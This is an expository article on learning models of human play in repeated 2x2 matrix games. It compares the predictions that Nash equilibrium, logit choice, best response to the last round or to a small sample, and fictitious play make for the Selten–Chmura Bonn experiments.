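# Learning models of human play in repeated matrix games and their predictions of mixed strategies

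## Repeated matrix games, mixed strategies and what counts as a good prediction

In a matrix game, two people each pick one action from a short list without seeing the other's pick, and a table determines what each earns. When people play the same game many times, their choices change with experience. Behavioural game theory, the branch of economics that builds models of play from laboratory data, describes this change with learning rules, which turn a player's past rounds into probabilities for that player's next action. A rule can be as simple as responding to the opponent's last move, or it can keep a running score for every action. Economists use these rules to predict how often people will choose each action over many rounds and what a particular person will do next.

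Standard game theory uses an equilibrium to predict how often players choose each action, without modelling how they learn. In *Behavioural Game Theory*, Camerer, Ho and Chong describe the modern view, in which equilibrium is the end point of some learning process that the theory leaves unspecified. A learning rule specifies that process, which may or may not end at the equilibrium.

### The running example and its equilibrium

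The game below is the first of twelve that students in Bonn played for *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008). The row player chooses U (up) or D (down) and the column player chooses L (left) or R (right). The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| **D** | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

The stage game is the matrix game that players play once in each round of a repeated experiment. Here the two payoffs add up to 18 in every cell, so the game is constant-sum. Whatever one player gains, the other loses, so the players have no reason to cooperate.

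A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff against the opponent's action. The row player's best response is U against L (10 rather than 9) and D against R (10 rather than 0). The column player's best response is R against U (18 rather than 8) and L against D (9 rather than 8). So in every cell, one of the two players would do better by switching. From UL, the column player would switch to R, then the row player to D, the column player back to L, and the row player back to U.

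No pair of fixed actions can settle such a game, but a pair of mixed strategies can. A mixed strategy is a probability for each available action. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each of which is a best response to the other. To find it, let $q$ be the probability of L. U then pays the row player $10q$ on average, and D pays $9q + 10(1-q)$, or $10 - q$. A row player who earned more from one action would simply play that action every time, so mixing makes sense only if the two are equal:

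$$10q = 10 - q, \qquad q = \tfrac{10}{11}.$$

Let $p$ be the probability that the row player chooses U. The column player's expected payoff is $8p + 9(1-p) = 9 - p$ from L and $18p + 8(1-p) = 8 + 10p$ from R. These are equal when $p = 1/11$. In equilibrium, the row player chooses U about 9% of the time and the column player chooses L about 91% of the time. This is the only equilibrium, and it gives every action positive probability, so economists call the game completely mixed.

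Each player's payoffs determine the other player's equilibrium weights. Suppose the row player's payoff at UL rises from 10 to 12 and nothing else changes. The row player is now indifferent between U and D when $12q = 10 - q$, so the column player's weight on L falls from 10/11 to 10/13. The row player's weight on U stays at 1/11, although most people would expect it to rise. Selten and Chmura call this a well-known counterintuitive property of the equilibrium.

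Against a column player who chooses L with probability 10/11, the row player earns the same 100/11 points per round from U, from D and from any mixture of them, so the row player's own earnings give no reason to prefer the weight 1/11. In *Man versus Nash*, Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011) paired people with a computer that played its equilibrium strategy. In one of their games, both players choose Left two-thirds of the time in equilibrium. Over the last 100 rounds, the proportion of Left choices differed significantly from two-thirds for 6 of 15 row players and 14 of 15 column players. The equilibrium therefore seems to have had little influence on how people played, even when their opponent was already playing it.

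### How the experiments run

Selten and Chmura's design is typical, though larger than most. They ran 54 sessions with 16 students each, and each session used one game. Every student knew the full payoff table and kept the same role for 200 rounds. The software split each session into two groups of four row players and four column players, and drew new pairs within each group every round. After each round, students learned the other player's choice and payoff, and their own running total. They could not take notes. They earned about 24 euros on average for one and a half to two hours, most of it in proportion to their points. Twelve groups played the running example. Players in a group meet repeatedly and influence each other's play, so each group counts as one independent observation.

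Other experiments differ in length and in how they match players. Jack Ochs's 1995 study used 56 to 64 rounds with random opponents. Shachat and colleagues ran 200 rounds in fixed pairs, with the computer taking over from round 24 without the players' knowledge. Matching affects what people can learn, since a fixed opponent may have habits worth studying and may be open to influence, whereas random matching makes the opponent something like a population average. Feedback also affects which learning rules people can use. A rule that favours actions with high past payoffs requires only the player's own payoffs, while one based on the opponent's past choices requires seeing those choices and knowing one's own payoff table.

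### People respond to their own payoffs

Ochs designed his experiment around the property that a player's own payoffs should not affect that player's equilibrium mix. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) describes the design. The row player earned $X$ at UL, 1 at DR and nothing elsewhere, and the column player earned 1 in the other two cells. Ochs set $X$ at 1, 4 or 9, with 16 people in each game. In equilibrium the row player chooses U half the time whatever $X$ is, while the column player chooses R with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9, respectively. Ochs's row players instead chose U more often when $X$ was higher.

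Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber later repeated the exercise with money payoffs, and Goeree and colleagues tabulate the results. With 90 cents at UL and 10 cents at DR, the share of U ranged from 0.61 to 0.68 across six sessions, always above the equilibrium share of 0.5. With 40 cents at UL, it was 0.46 in one session and 0.64 in another. Two sessions are too few to estimate the effect of raising the UL payoff from 40 to 90 cents, but the six sessions at 90 cents leave little doubt that players chose U more often than equilibrium predicts.

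The own-payoff effect also appears in games played only once. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), Goeree and Holt had people play a similar game once. When the row player's payoff in the top-left cell was 80 cents, 48% chose the top row. When it was 320 cents, 96% did, and when it was 44 cents, 8% did. The equilibrium share is 50% in all three cases. Players in a one-shot game have no history to learn from, so some of the effect must be present before any learning starts.

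The running example fits the pattern. Selten and Chmura's row players chose U in 7.9% of rounds, close to equilibrium, but the column players chose L in only 69.0%. This would be expected if the chance of earning 18 points led some of them to choose R.

### The logit rule

A strict best response jumps from one action to the other as soon as their expected payoffs cross. Real choices are more gradual. Most models therefore use the logit rule, which turns scores into choice probabilities. With expected payoffs $E_U$ and $E_D$ as the scores, it gives

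$$P(U) = \frac{e^{\lambda E_U}}{e^{\lambda E_U} + e^{\lambda E_D}},$$

where $\lambda$ measures sensitivity. At $\lambda = 0$ the player tosses a coin, and as $\lambda$ grows the rule approaches strict best response. In learning models the scores are usually "attractions", running tallies that the model updates after each round, and Camerer and colleagues put them through the same formula.

A row player in the running example who believes that L has probability 0.8 expects 8 from U and 9.2 from D. With $\lambda = 1$, the probability of U is $1/(1 + e^{1.2})$, or about 0.23. With $\lambda = 5$, it is about 0.002. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$, so a value of $\lambda$ means little without the units of payoff.

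The rule implies an own-payoff effect. If the payoff at UL rises from 10 to 12 while the belief stays at 0.8, the probability of U rises from 0.23 to about 0.60. The rule also moves play away from the Nash equilibrium, in which U has probability 1/11. If the column player chooses L 10/11 of the time, the two scores are equal, and a logit player chooses U half the time for any $\lambda$.

Goeree and colleagues calculated how people would play if both players followed the logit rule and each responded to the other's actual probabilities. For Ochs's games, the predicted share of U rises with $X$, as it should, but too steeply. The predictions fit the data once they added risk aversion, which makes a payoff of 9 worth less than nine times a payoff of 1. But Ochs had paid people in lottery tickets to remove the effects of risk aversion, so Goeree and colleagues conclude that this procedure failed.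 They may well be right, since evidence on the procedure is mixed, but the estimated "risk aversion" could instead reflect some other reason why people undervalue a high payoff.

### Two prediction tasks and how to score them

Proportions of play are the shares of rounds, within a stated block, in which players choose each action. To predict them from a learning rule, researchers usually run simulations. In *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games*, Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012) filled groups of eight with computer agents that all followed the same rule and learned only from each other's moves. They had the agents play 200 rounds against one another and repeated this 500 times for each of the twelve Bonn games. For a round-by-round prediction, the researcher instead gives the rule everything a real person has seen so far and calculates the probability of each action in the next round.

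Mean squared error suits the first task. It is the average of the squared gaps between predicted and observed proportions, and smaller is better. For the Nash equilibrium of the running example the two squared gaps add up to

$$(0.091 - 0.079)^2 + (0.909 - 0.690)^2 \approx 0.048,$$

nearly all of it from the column player. Selten and Chmura measured the distance to each of the twelve groups separately and averaged, which gives 0.057. The extra 0.009 is the spread of the groups around their own mean, and no theory that makes one prediction per game can get rid of it.

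Many researchers score predictions of single choices by their log-likelihood, the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to the actions people took. An action adds −0.11 if its predicted probability was 0.9, −0.69 if it was 0.5, and −2.30 if it was 0.1. Totals closer to zero are better. If a model gives probability zero to an action that a person then takes, the total is minus infinity, so researchers need to add some noise to a strict best-response rule before scoring it this way.

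Chmura and colleagues used a more lenient measure, a quadratic score equal to $1 - 2(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the action taken. Giving each of the two actions a probability of 0.5 scores 0.5. Their students repeated their previous choice 74% of the time, yet a rule that always predicts repetition with certainty scores only about 0.48, because it scores −1 in the other 26% of cases. On the same figures, a rule that predicts repetition with probability 0.74 would score about 0.62, only slightly below the 0.637 scored by the best learning model in the study.

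A model can do well on proportions and still miss the sequence entirely. One row player in Shachat and colleagues' experiment chose Left in 61 of the last 100 rounds, which a statistical test cannot distinguish from the equilibrium two-thirds. But the order was nothing like random. With 61 Lefts and 39 Rights, a random order would contain about 49 unbroken streaks. The test statistic for this player, −9.63, corresponds to three. The equilibrium mixture, giving Left a probability of two-thirds in every round, has a log-likelihood of about −67 on these choices. A rule that repeats the last action with probability 0.95 gets about −11. On proportions the order reverses: left to run by itself, the repetition rule would drift towards an even split between Left and Right. (The streaks cost this player nothing, because the computer did not try to exploit them.)

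A model can also predict the next choice well but fail to reproduce how often people choose each action. Self-tuning experience-weighted attraction, the model that scored 0.637, predicted the next choice better than any other model in the study. It updates a score for each action from both the payoff received and the payoffs the player could have had. When Chmura and colleagues simulated it, however, the agents chose each action roughly half the time in all twelve games. In the running example, the frequencies of U and L were both 0.499. Chmura and colleagues suspect a feedback loop, in which agents adjust to an inaccurate history and so produce more inaccurate history for each other. This loop doesn't arise in the round-by-round task because real people supply the history.

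A model with a parameter that can adjust to the data will fit them better than a model without one, which makes the two hard to compare. A 2×2 game has only two proportions to predict, and Chmura and colleagues note that a parameter fitted separately to each game "does half the job". They instead allowed each model one parameter value for all twelve games. Even so, the best $\lambda$ for self-tuning experience-weighted attraction was 0.2775 for predicting proportions and 0.436 for predicting the next choice, and they chose both values using the same data they scored the model on.

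An out-of-sample test avoids this by scoring the model on games, rounds or players that were not used to estimate it. Goeree and colleagues came close to such a test with a game in which each player had a safe action, paying 200 or 160 cents, and a risky one, paying 370 or 10. The same people also chose between lotteries with those payoffs, so the test did not cover new players. Using estimates of noise and risk aversion from the lottery choices alone, the model predicted proportions in the game close to those observed. Column players were observed taking the risky action 35% of the time, compared with 53% in the Nash equilibrium. Across three sets of experiments with different people, the estimates of risk aversion stayed between 0.42 and 0.44, while the noise parameter, the inverse of $\lambda$, ranged from 0.010 to 0.150. Goeree and colleagues attribute that spread to differences in payoff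 scales, subject pools and procedures, so it remains unclear what value of $\lambda$ a modeller should use for a new experiment.

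## Best response to the last round or to a small sample

The simplest learning rule is myopic best response. In each round, a player chooses the action with the highest payoff against the opponent's last action, ignoring later rounds. The rule comes from Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of a duopoly, a market with two sellers, in which the firms take turns setting the most profitable output given their rival's last output. This process converges to the Nash equilibrium in some duopolies, according to *Cournot Learning* (2005), an entry in an online glossary of game theory. Suppose that the price is 12 minus total output and that production costs nothing. The best response to a rival's output of $x$ is then $(12 - x)/2$. If one firm starts at 6, the other chooses 3, the first cuts back to 4.5, and the other goes up to 3.75. Each step halves the distance to the equilibrium output of 4.

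To use the rule, a player needs to know only their own payoff table and the opponent's last action, not the opponent's payoffs or anything from earlier rounds.

### The same cycle in every completely mixed 2×2 game

Outputs can change by small amounts, but a player in a matrix game has to switch from one action to another. In each cell of the running example, only one player would gain by switching, so two players who follow the rule cycle from UL to UR, DR, DL and back to UL. Each player chooses each action exactly half the time.

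This earns the row player 10, 0, 10 and 9 points over the four rounds, or 7.25 on average. Choosing D every time would guarantee at least 9 per round.

Every completely mixed 2×2 game without tied payoffs produces this cycle. The players can't both be content in the same cell, because that cell would be a pure-strategy equilibrium. They also can't both want to leave the same cell. Suppose they both wanted to leave UL, so that the row player prefers D against L and the column player prefers R against U. The row player would then be content at DL. Since DL is not an equilibrium either, the column player must also prefer R against D. The column player would then never play L, and the game would not be completely mixed. So exactly one player switches in each round. That player is then content and the other switches next, which brings them back to the starting cell after four rounds.

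The argument uses only the order of the payoffs, so raising the row player's payoff at UL from 10 to 1,000 does not change the cycle. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, make the same point by replacing each player's best payoff against each opposing action with 1 and every other payoff with 0, which does not change the path of best responses. (Their players move alternately, which gives the same cycle here.) They also show that such cycles are common in larger games. Among randomly generated games with ten actions per player and a correlation of −0.7 between the two players' payoffs, only 2.7% had no cycle.

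Random matching does not help, because the share of row players choosing U still averages one half over time. Let $p$ be that share and $q$ the share of column players choosing L. If everyone responds to their last opponent, then on average next round's $p$ is this round's $q$, and next round's $q$ is $1 - p$. After two rounds, $p$ has therefore become $1 - p$ on average, and the mean of these two values is one half.

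The half-and-half prediction fits the proportions of the Bonn students' choices poorly. Its squared error is about 0.213, compared with 0.048 for the Nash equilibrium. The rule needs an addition before the size of the payoffs can affect its predictions.

### Adding noise

One candidate is the logit rule, applied to the payoffs against the opponent's last action. In the running example, U beats D by 1 point against L and loses by 10 against R. A row player therefore answers L with U with probability $a = 1/(1 + e^{-\lambda})$, and R with U with probability $b = 1/(1 + e^{10\lambda})$. The column player's payoff differences are the same size, so $a$ is also the probability of answering D with L, and $b$ that of answering U with L. In the long run,

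$$p = aq + b(1-q), \qquad q = a(1-p) + bp.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, these give 0.35 for U and 0.48 for L. With $\lambda = 0.3$, they give 0.27 and 0.43. Payoffs now affect the weights, but the predictions still don't fit the data. For any value of $\lambda$, U never falls below about 0.27 and L never rises above one half, whereas the students chose L more than two-thirds of the time. Noise makes L less common because the column player gains 10 points by answering U with R but only 1 by answering D with L, so noise disrupts the second response far more.

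*A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) studies noise in a wider family of rules that includes myopic best response as a limiting case. In completely mixed games, players who adapt quickly tend to keep cycling, sometimes chaotically. With enough noise, play settles near an even split between the two actions, which may be far from the Nash equilibrium.

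### Inertia in a large population

Another possibility is that people rarely reconsider. Imagine a large population of row players and another of column players, where only a few people revise their action at any moment, and those few choose a best response to the current proportions on the other side. Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, credits this "best response dynamic" to Itzhak Gilboa and Akihiko Matsui and to Josef Hofbauer. For two populations it reads

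$$\dot p = B_1(q) - p, \qquad \dot q = B_2(p) - q,$$

where $B_1$ is 1 when U is the row player's best response and 0 when D is, and $B_2$ does the same for L and R. One unit of time is long enough for the number of revisions to equal the number of people.

In a completely mixed 2×2 game, this process converges to the Nash equilibrium. The proof is short for a constant-sum game such as the running example. Let $M$ be the most that a row player could earn against the current $q$, and $m$ the least to which a column player could hold the row players, given the current $p$. The gap $M - m$ is the total that one player on each side could gain by switching to a best response. If $v$ is the row player's payoff when both sides play their current best responses, then $\dot M = v - M$ and $\dot m = v - m$, and subtracting gives

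$$\frac{d}{dt}(M - m) = -(M - m).$$

So the gap shrinks exponentially and is zero only in equilibrium. In the running example, if play starts from an even split, the gap falls from 4.5 points to about 0.22 after three units of time. The result also holds for the other completely mixed 2×2 games because each has the same best responses as some constant-sum game.

Inertia therefore makes the payoffs matter, but it also restores the Nash prediction, including the 91% for L, which was far from how often the students played L. A player's own payoffs again have no effect on that player's long-run mix.

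Convergence requires that very few people revise at once. If a tenth of each population revises every round, the running example settles into a 29-round cycle in which the share of L swings between 0.36 and 0.92. Over the cycle, L averages 0.69 and U averages 0.07. If one person in a hundred revises, L averages about 0.86. The averages for a tenth are very close to how the Bonn students played, but this match deserves little weight, because there was no reason to choose a tenth in advance and groups of eight are not a large population.

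### Best response to a small sample

Players may instead know only roughly how often the other side plays each action, from a handful of observations. In Reinhard Selten's action-sampling equilibrium, each player draws a random sample of $n$ past actions from the other side and chooses the best response to it, or tosses a coin if both actions do equally well. Play is in equilibrium when these responses produce the same proportions of actions that the players sample from. Osawa traces the general idea to a 2003 paper by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who used it to study voting.

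Let $c_L$ be the row player's gain from choosing U rather than D against L, and $c_R$ the gain from D rather than U against R. If the sample contains $k$ Ls, U is the better response when $kc_L > (n-k)c_R$, that is, when the share of Ls exceeds $c_R/(c_L + c_R)$. The number of Ls has a binomial distribution, so

$$p = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}\, u(k),$$

where $u(k)$ is 1 if $k/n$ is above the threshold, ½ if it is equal to it and 0 if it is below. For the column player, let $d_U$ be the gain from R against U, $d_D$ the gain from L against D, and $m$ the number of Ds in the sample. Then

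$$q = \sum_{m=0}^{n} \binom{n}{m} (1-p)^m p^{\,n-m}\, l(m),$$

where $l(m)$ is 1, ½ or 0 according to whether $m/n$ is above, equal to or below $d_U/(d_U + d_D)$.

In the running example both thresholds are 10/11. With a sample of seven, six Ls out of seven is only 0.857, so a row player chooses U only after seeing seven Ls. In the same way, a column player chooses L only after seeing seven Ds. All the other terms drop out, which leaves

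$$p = q^7, \qquad q = (1-p)^7, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = (1-p)^{49}.$$

The left side of the last equation rises with $p$ and the right side falls, so there is only one solution, in which U has probability 0.057 and L has probability 0.664. The squared distance from the observed proportions is about 0.001.

The Nash equilibrium does not hold under this kind of sampling. If column players chose L 10/11 of the time, about 51% of samples of seven would contain only Ls, and about half the row players would choose U. Nearly all the column players' samples would then contain at least one U, and column players would move to R. The two groups' choices are consistent with each other only when column players choose L much less often.

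The prediction depends a good deal on the sample size:

| Sample size | U | L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.276 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 0.176 | 0.560 |
| 5 | 0.091 | 0.620 |
| 7 | 0.057 | 0.664 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.712 |
| 12 | 0.090 | 0.705 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| Observed | 0.079 | 0.690 |

A sample of one gives the same even split as responding to the last round. U then becomes rarer as the sample grows, because every sampled move must be L to justify U, and this is less likely in a larger sample. The frequency of U jumps back up at a sample size of twelve, where 11 Ls out of 12 (0.917) are enough. For very large samples, the prediction approaches the Nash equilibrium.

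Changes in payoffs produce similar jumps. As long as the row player's payoff at UL stays below about 10.67, that player chooses U only if all seven sampled actions are L, and the prediction doesn't change. At 12, six Ls are enough, and the predicted share of U rises to 0.086 while that of L falls to 0.53. Action sampling therefore implies an own-payoff effect, but it occurs in steps. Selten and Chmura prove that raising one of a player's payoffs never lowers the equilibrium probability of the action that earns it, and that a large enough increase always raises that probability. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten has no effect, whereas under the logit rule it would make choices far more sensitive.

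Selten and Chmura took the sample size of seven from George Miller's 1956 paper on the "magical number seven", which concerns the limits of short-term memory. They call this support "admittedly quite weak". *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games* (Selten and Chmura, 2005), a first version of the study, already used the name "sample-7 equilibrium". They later compared sample sizes from two to ten on the twelve Bonn games and reported that seven fitted best.

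That result now looks doubtful. In *A Correction and Re-Examination of "Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 x 2 Games"*, Brunner, Camerer and Goeree found errors in the study's calculations, which Selten and Chmura acknowledged in a 2011 reply written with Sebastian Goerg. They also noted in the reply that four estimates of the best-fitting sample size by Brunner and colleagues, based partly on other experiments, ranged from 1 to 12. In the running example, a sample size of twelve fits the average proportions slightly better than seven. Seven is best seen as a convention that happens to work well here, and there is little reason to think people really draw seven observations.

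Aurell and Karreskog (2020), in *Stochastic Stability of a Recency Weighted Sampling Dynamic*, studied how play can reach an equilibrium, which an equilibrium condition alone does not show. In each round, new players draw a fixed number of past actions at random, with recent rounds more likely to be drawn, and choose a best response to them, apart from occasional mistakes. In any 2×2 game whose only equilibrium is completely mixed, the sampling probabilities end up concentrated around a single rest point, and they stay closer to it when old rounds lose weight more slowly. Without the mistakes, the condition for this rest point is the same as for action-sampling equilibrium.

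The random draw matters here. Aurell and Karreskog also give an example in which both players respond to all of the last nine rounds rather than a random sample of them. Play again cycles, because it depends as much on the round that drops out of memory as on the one that enters.

Osawa combines sampling with logit choice. When the sample size $n$ is large, sampling has roughly the same effect as adding a bonus to some payoffs, and the bonus is proportional to $1/n$. With two actions, Osawa's formula gives the larger bonus to the action that the player would otherwise choose less often, so sampling error pulls choices towards an even split. This shift is systematic, so averaging over more rounds would not remove it.

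Small samples can produce mixing that theory would not otherwise predict. In a hawk–dove game, two players each choose between an aggressive and a yielding action, and in the stable equilibria one side is always aggressive and the other always yields. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021) show in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* that populations can instead converge to a state in which both sides mix, if people occasionally revise their action after looking at a few past interactions.

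### How many people respond only to the last round?

The Bonn data limit how many row players could have strictly best responded to the last round. A row player who used this rule in the running example would choose U after every L. Column players chose L 69% of the time, so such a player would choose U in about 69% of rounds. Row players overall chose U in only 7.9%. Even if last-round responders made all of those choices, they could be no more than about 11% of row players (0.079/0.690).

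This does not rule out looser versions of the rule. Answering L with U gains one point and risks ten, and some people may best-respond to the last round only when there is more to gain. By the same reasoning, up to three-quarters of the column players could have been following the rule, which is a much weaker limit.

Estimates from other games suggest that people differ in how much weight they give to older rounds. In *Individual Learning in Normal Form Games* (1997), Yin-Wong Cheung and Daniel Friedman fitted a model of beliefs to individual players, with a parameter for how quickly each one discounts older rounds. At one extreme only the last round counts, and at the other all past rounds count equally, as in fictitious play. Some players were close to the first extreme, some were close to the second and some were in between. Versions of the model that gave everyone the same parameter fitted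 significantly worse and sometimes led to wrong conclusions.

That last finding affects how to read estimates for whole groups. Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, estimated that players carry over roughly 80% to 100% of their past scores from one round to the next, whereas someone who responded only to the last round would carry over nothing. At 80%, an observation from five rounds before the latest one still has about a third as much weight. The typical player's memory therefore seems to go back well beyond one round, but an estimate for the whole group could easily hide a minority who respond only to the last one.

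## Fictitious play and beliefs formed from past play

In fictitious play, a player counts all of the opponent's past actions, treats the share of each action as its probability in the next round, and chooses the best response to those probabilities. Every past round counts equally, whereas a player who best-responds to the last round ignores all earlier ones. Fictitious play would be a sensible way to learn about an opponent who drew every action from the same fixed mixture.

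George Brown devised the rule to solve games, not to describe people. His RAND Corporation memorandum, *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (Brown, 1949), presented several processes whose resting states solve a matrix game, including versions for digital computers. The name "fictitious play" comes from his 1951 paper, in which the players take turns, so the second player's count already includes the first player's latest move. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that almost all later work has both players update at the same time. The example below does the same, since people in experiments choose simultaneously.

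### The running example, round by round

The row player should choose U when they believe the probability of L is above 10/11, and the column player should choose L when they believe the probability of U is below 1/11. Suppose play starts at UL and an indifferent player repeats their last action.

| Round | Row player's belief in L | Column player's belief in U | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | U, L |
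| 2 | 1/1 | 1/1 | U, R |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2/2 | D, R |
| 4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | D, R |
| 5 | 1/4 | 2/4 | D, R |
| 24 | 1/23 | 2/23 | D, L |
| 25 | 2/24 | 2/24 | D, L |
| 244 | 221/243 | 2/243 | U, L |
| 267 | 244/266 | 25/266 | U, R |

Between the rounds listed, both players repeat their actions. The column player chooses R from round 2 to round 23 because the two early Us take that long to fall below 1/11 of the total. The column player then chooses L from round 24 to round 243. In each of these 220 rounds, U would give the row player 10 rather than 9, but the row player keeps choosing D because the 22 old Rs still count in full.

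### What converges

Brown conjectured that the process would find the value of any zero-sum game, which is the average payoff that the row player can guarantee and that the column player can keep the row player from exceeding. Robinson (1951) proved this in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*. The result also covers constant-sum games, because subtracting a constant from every payoff (9 in the running example) makes them zero-sum.

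The theorem concerns two bounds on the game's value. The upper bound is the most the row player could have earned per round by using a single action against all the column player's past actions. The lower bound is the least the row player could have earned per round if the column player had used a single action against all the row player's past actions. In the example, the bounds are 9.75 and 5 after four rounds, and 9.11 and 9.01 after 200 rounds. The value is 100/11, or about 9.09. Robinson showed that both bounds always converge to the value, whichever action each player starts with and whether the players move simultaneously or in turn.

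The proof works by induction on the size of the matrix. It divides the history into long blocks of equal length and tracks the total gap, which is the distance between the bounds times the number of rounds. If every action of both players was a best response at some point in a block, no action's total payoff can be far below the others', and the total gap at the end of the block is at most four times the block length times the largest payoff. If some action was never a best response during a block, the players behaved as they would in a smaller game without it. By induction, the theorem holds for that smaller game, so the total gap grew by only a small fraction of the block length. In both cases the total gap grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the distance between the bounds goes to zero.

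The running example has only one equilibrium, so the shares of U and L must approach 1/11 and 10/11. In 1961, Koichi Miyasawa extended the convergence result to 2×2 games that are not constant-sum, though Berger notes that the proof relies on a particular tie-breaking rule. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley gave an example of a 3×3 game in which fictitious play can fail to converge.

The shares converge, and so do the beliefs built from them, but the choices never settle in a completely mixed game. In the first 200 rounds of the example, the two players switch actions only three times in total, while the Bonn students switched in about a quarter of rounds.

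If the shares settle, they settle at a Nash equilibrium. The share of any action that is worse than another against the limiting belief eventually falls to zero. Any action that keeps a positive share must therefore be a best response to that belief, which is the definition of equilibrium. In the long run, fictitious play thus predicts the same wrong weights as the equilibrium and, like it, no own-payoff effect. The errors are already visible after 200 rounds, the length of the Bonn experiment. With the start used here, the predicted shares are then 1% for U and 89% for L. Their squared distance from the observed 7.9% and 69.0% is about 0.045, compared with 0.048 for the Nash equilibrium.

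### Patterns that neither player notices

Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps raised a different objection in 1993. How often each player chooses each action can converge to the equilibrium frequencies while the two players' choices together follow an obvious pattern. Neither player notices the pattern because each counts actions and ignores their order.

Vidal's *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, an introduction for computer scientists, gives an example of how this happens. Two players do well only if one chooses A and the other chooses B. Each starts as if the other had already chosen A once and B one and a half times, so both expect B and choose A. That brings the count for A to 2, so both now expect A and choose B, which brings the count for B to 2.5, and so on. The share of each action approaches one half, as in the game's mixed equilibrium. But the players always choose the same action as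 each other, so they get the worst possible payoff in every round, whereas two people who really mixed in this way would choose different actions half the time.

Convergence of the shares is therefore weak support for the idea that people learn to play an equilibrium. The players would have to keep believing that the opponent mixes at random despite growing evidence against it. In the running example, a row player who looked at the order of moves would have noticed the run of Ls long before round 244.

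### Discounting older rounds

One remedy is to give older rounds less weight. Let $x_t$ be 1 if the opponent chose L in round $t$ and 0 otherwise. In the version that Cheung and Friedman fitted to individual players, the belief in L for the next round is

$$b_{t+1} = \frac{x_t + \gamma x_{t-1} + \gamma^2 x_{t-2} + \dots + \gamma^{t-1}x_1}{1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{t-1}}.$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives Brown's rule, and $\gamma = 0$ gives myopic best response. If the opponent has chosen L, L and then R, the probability the player assigns to L is 0.67 with $\gamma = 1$, 0.43 with $\gamma = 0.5$ and 0 with $\gamma = 0$.

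Discounting makes players react much sooner. With $\gamma = 0.8$, eleven Ls in a row are enough to make U the best response, however many Rs came before them. Discounting also prevents convergence, because even after a long history each new round moves the belief a fixed fraction $1-\gamma$ of the way towards the latest action. The calculation is the same as for the large population in which a fraction $1-\gamma$ of people revise in each round, so two players with $\gamma = 0.9$ end up in the 29-round cycle described earlier.

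| $\gamma$ | Long-run share of U | Long-run share of L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Observed | 0.08 | 0.69 |

A player's own payoffs now have some effect. With $\gamma = 0.9$, raising the payoff at UL to 12 increases U's share from 7% to about 9%. Camerer and Ho's estimates of the fraction of past scores that players carry over range from 0.8 to 1. This range includes 0.9, which makes the close match to the Bonn data a little more interesting than it was for the population model. But values in that range give predictions for L from 58% to 91%, so the estimates would not have identified the right prediction in advance. A strict best response to discounted beliefs also implies a perfectly regular cycle, so the model gives probability zero to every choice that departs from that cycle.

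### Stochastic fictitious play and quantal response equilibrium

Stochastic fictitious play forms beliefs in the same way as fictitious play but replaces the strict best response with the logit rule. In the running example, U's expected payoff minus D's is $11q - 10$ when the row player believes L has probability $q$, and L's expected payoff minus R's is $1 - 11p$ when the column player believes U has probability $p$.

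Suppose that all past rounds count equally. After round $t+1$, the row player's belief moves from $q$ to

$$q + \frac{1}{t+1}(x_{t+1} - q).$$

The average movement is zero when the column player's probability of choosing L equals the row player's belief $q$, and the same must hold for U and $p$. At a rest point, then, both beliefs are correct:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(11q - 10)}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(1 - 11p)}}.$$

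Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced this pair of conditions in 1995 as the logit quantal response equilibrium, which Goeree and colleagues calculated for Ochs's games. Players have correct beliefs, as in a Nash equilibrium, but unlike in a Nash equilibrium they sometimes choose the worse action. They do so less often when it would lower their expected payoff by more. Theorists have proved that stochastic fictitious play converges to an equilibrium of this kind in almost all 2×2 games. If players discount old rounds, their beliefs keep fluctuating because the weight on the latest round never shrinks to zero.

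The two equations have no neat solution, but a computer solves them easily:

| $\lambda$ | U | L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.094 | 0.496 |
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.628 |
| 1.5 | 0.036 | 0.711 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.762 |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.858 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| Observed | 0.079 | 0.690 |

With $\lambda = 1.5$, the squared error is about 0.002, roughly a twentieth of the Nash equilibrium's. Some of this improvement comes from choosing $\lambda$ after seeing the data. Still, the same noise did not improve the predictions for players who respond only to the last round, because they switched after every chance move by the opponent, while players who average over many rounds apply the noise to a stable belief.

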